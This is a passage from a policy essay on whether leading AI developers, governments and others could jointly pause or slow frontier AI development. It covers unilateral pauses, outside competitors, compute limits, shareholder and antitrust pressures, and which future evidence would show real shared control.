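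A pause by one company could test whether the others would follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading developer stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody else pauses. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer's more cautious promise, which is that it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do so too. If every company promised only that, each would wait for another to start. Irving adds that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, as a conditional promise requires.

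### Rivals, newcomers, investors and courts

On the other reading, the developers can't stop the race, because anyone who slowed down would lose their place to someone who didn't. OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever came close to saying this in 2023, when they wrote that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and the number of developers was rising quickly. They thought stopping its development would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

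Outsiders limit how long an agreement can delay the race. Suppose the members of a pact are six months ahead of the nearest outsider and won't let it overtake them. If they stop completely, the outsider catches up in six months. If they go at half speed, it catches up in a year, but by then they have made six months' worth of normal progress. Either way, they have delayed the race by six months. The delay could be longer if the outsider depended on copying them, since it would then slow down too.

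In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues on similar grounds that a slowdown in the United States alone won't be enough. He thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risks very small, while the American lead over China is far shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach a deal with China, resuming slowly only if that failed. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

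A deal between the two governments could cover most of the likely newcomers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that limits the computation used in training and tracks AI chips to detect violations. It describes the plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warns that better development methods could weaken it. There are signs that this has already happened. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that training most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations each, and often far fewer. A limit of 10^26 operations would not have prevented the training of those models.

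Investors and courts may also make the race harder to stop. Shareholders who bought into a fast-growing company could try to replace a chief executive who gave up its lead. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could make it expensive just to discuss a slowdown. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concerns inside the companies that working together would attract antitrust scrutiny.

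These two obstacles are easier to remove than the newcomers, because they depend on rules that a government can change. Another article in Lawfare proposes that US regulators promise to weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith joint safety research by companies, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. But if a government has to act before the companies can, the two share the power to stop the race.

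### What would show who is right

It is usually hard to tell whether an outcome would change if the participants wanted something else, but some AI developers now do want something else. In 2023 Amodei saw little point in slowing down, and he now argues for it. OpenAI's leaders once called superintelligence nearly unstoppable and have since proposed limits on it. If the developers share control over the pace of AI development, that pace should now begin to change.

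It is too early to say whether it has. 机器之心 points out that Kaplan's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model is well ahead of anything Anthropic has released. Development clearly continued during the talks, but nobody had promised to stop it, and Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a later model.

Future figures should be more useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power and how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic expects these numbers to shift if developers coordinate. An agreement would probably be having an effect if several companies published such figures, outside auditors confirmed them, and the share of computing power used for capability research fell at all of them after the agreement. A fall at only one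 company could just mean that it had more customers to serve.

The best evidence for shared control would be a verified limit that holds after a new competitor enters the race. Suppose four developers agree not to train a model beyond a certain level until they can monitor it properly, and a year later a fifth company reaches that level. If the four persuade it to join and the limit holds, they have real joint power. If a government has to force the fifth company to comply, that government has part of the control. If the four drop the limit within weeks, they could slow the race only while nobody was close behind.

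Other signs would suggest that the participants have no power at all to stop the race. Companies might keep raising each limit just before one of them was due to reach it. A board might remove a leader for keeping to an agreement, or a court might forbid the agreement. Auditors might report a serious breach that nobody was willing to punish. Developers have proposed limits but have not agreed on one, so no limit has yet been tested in these ways.
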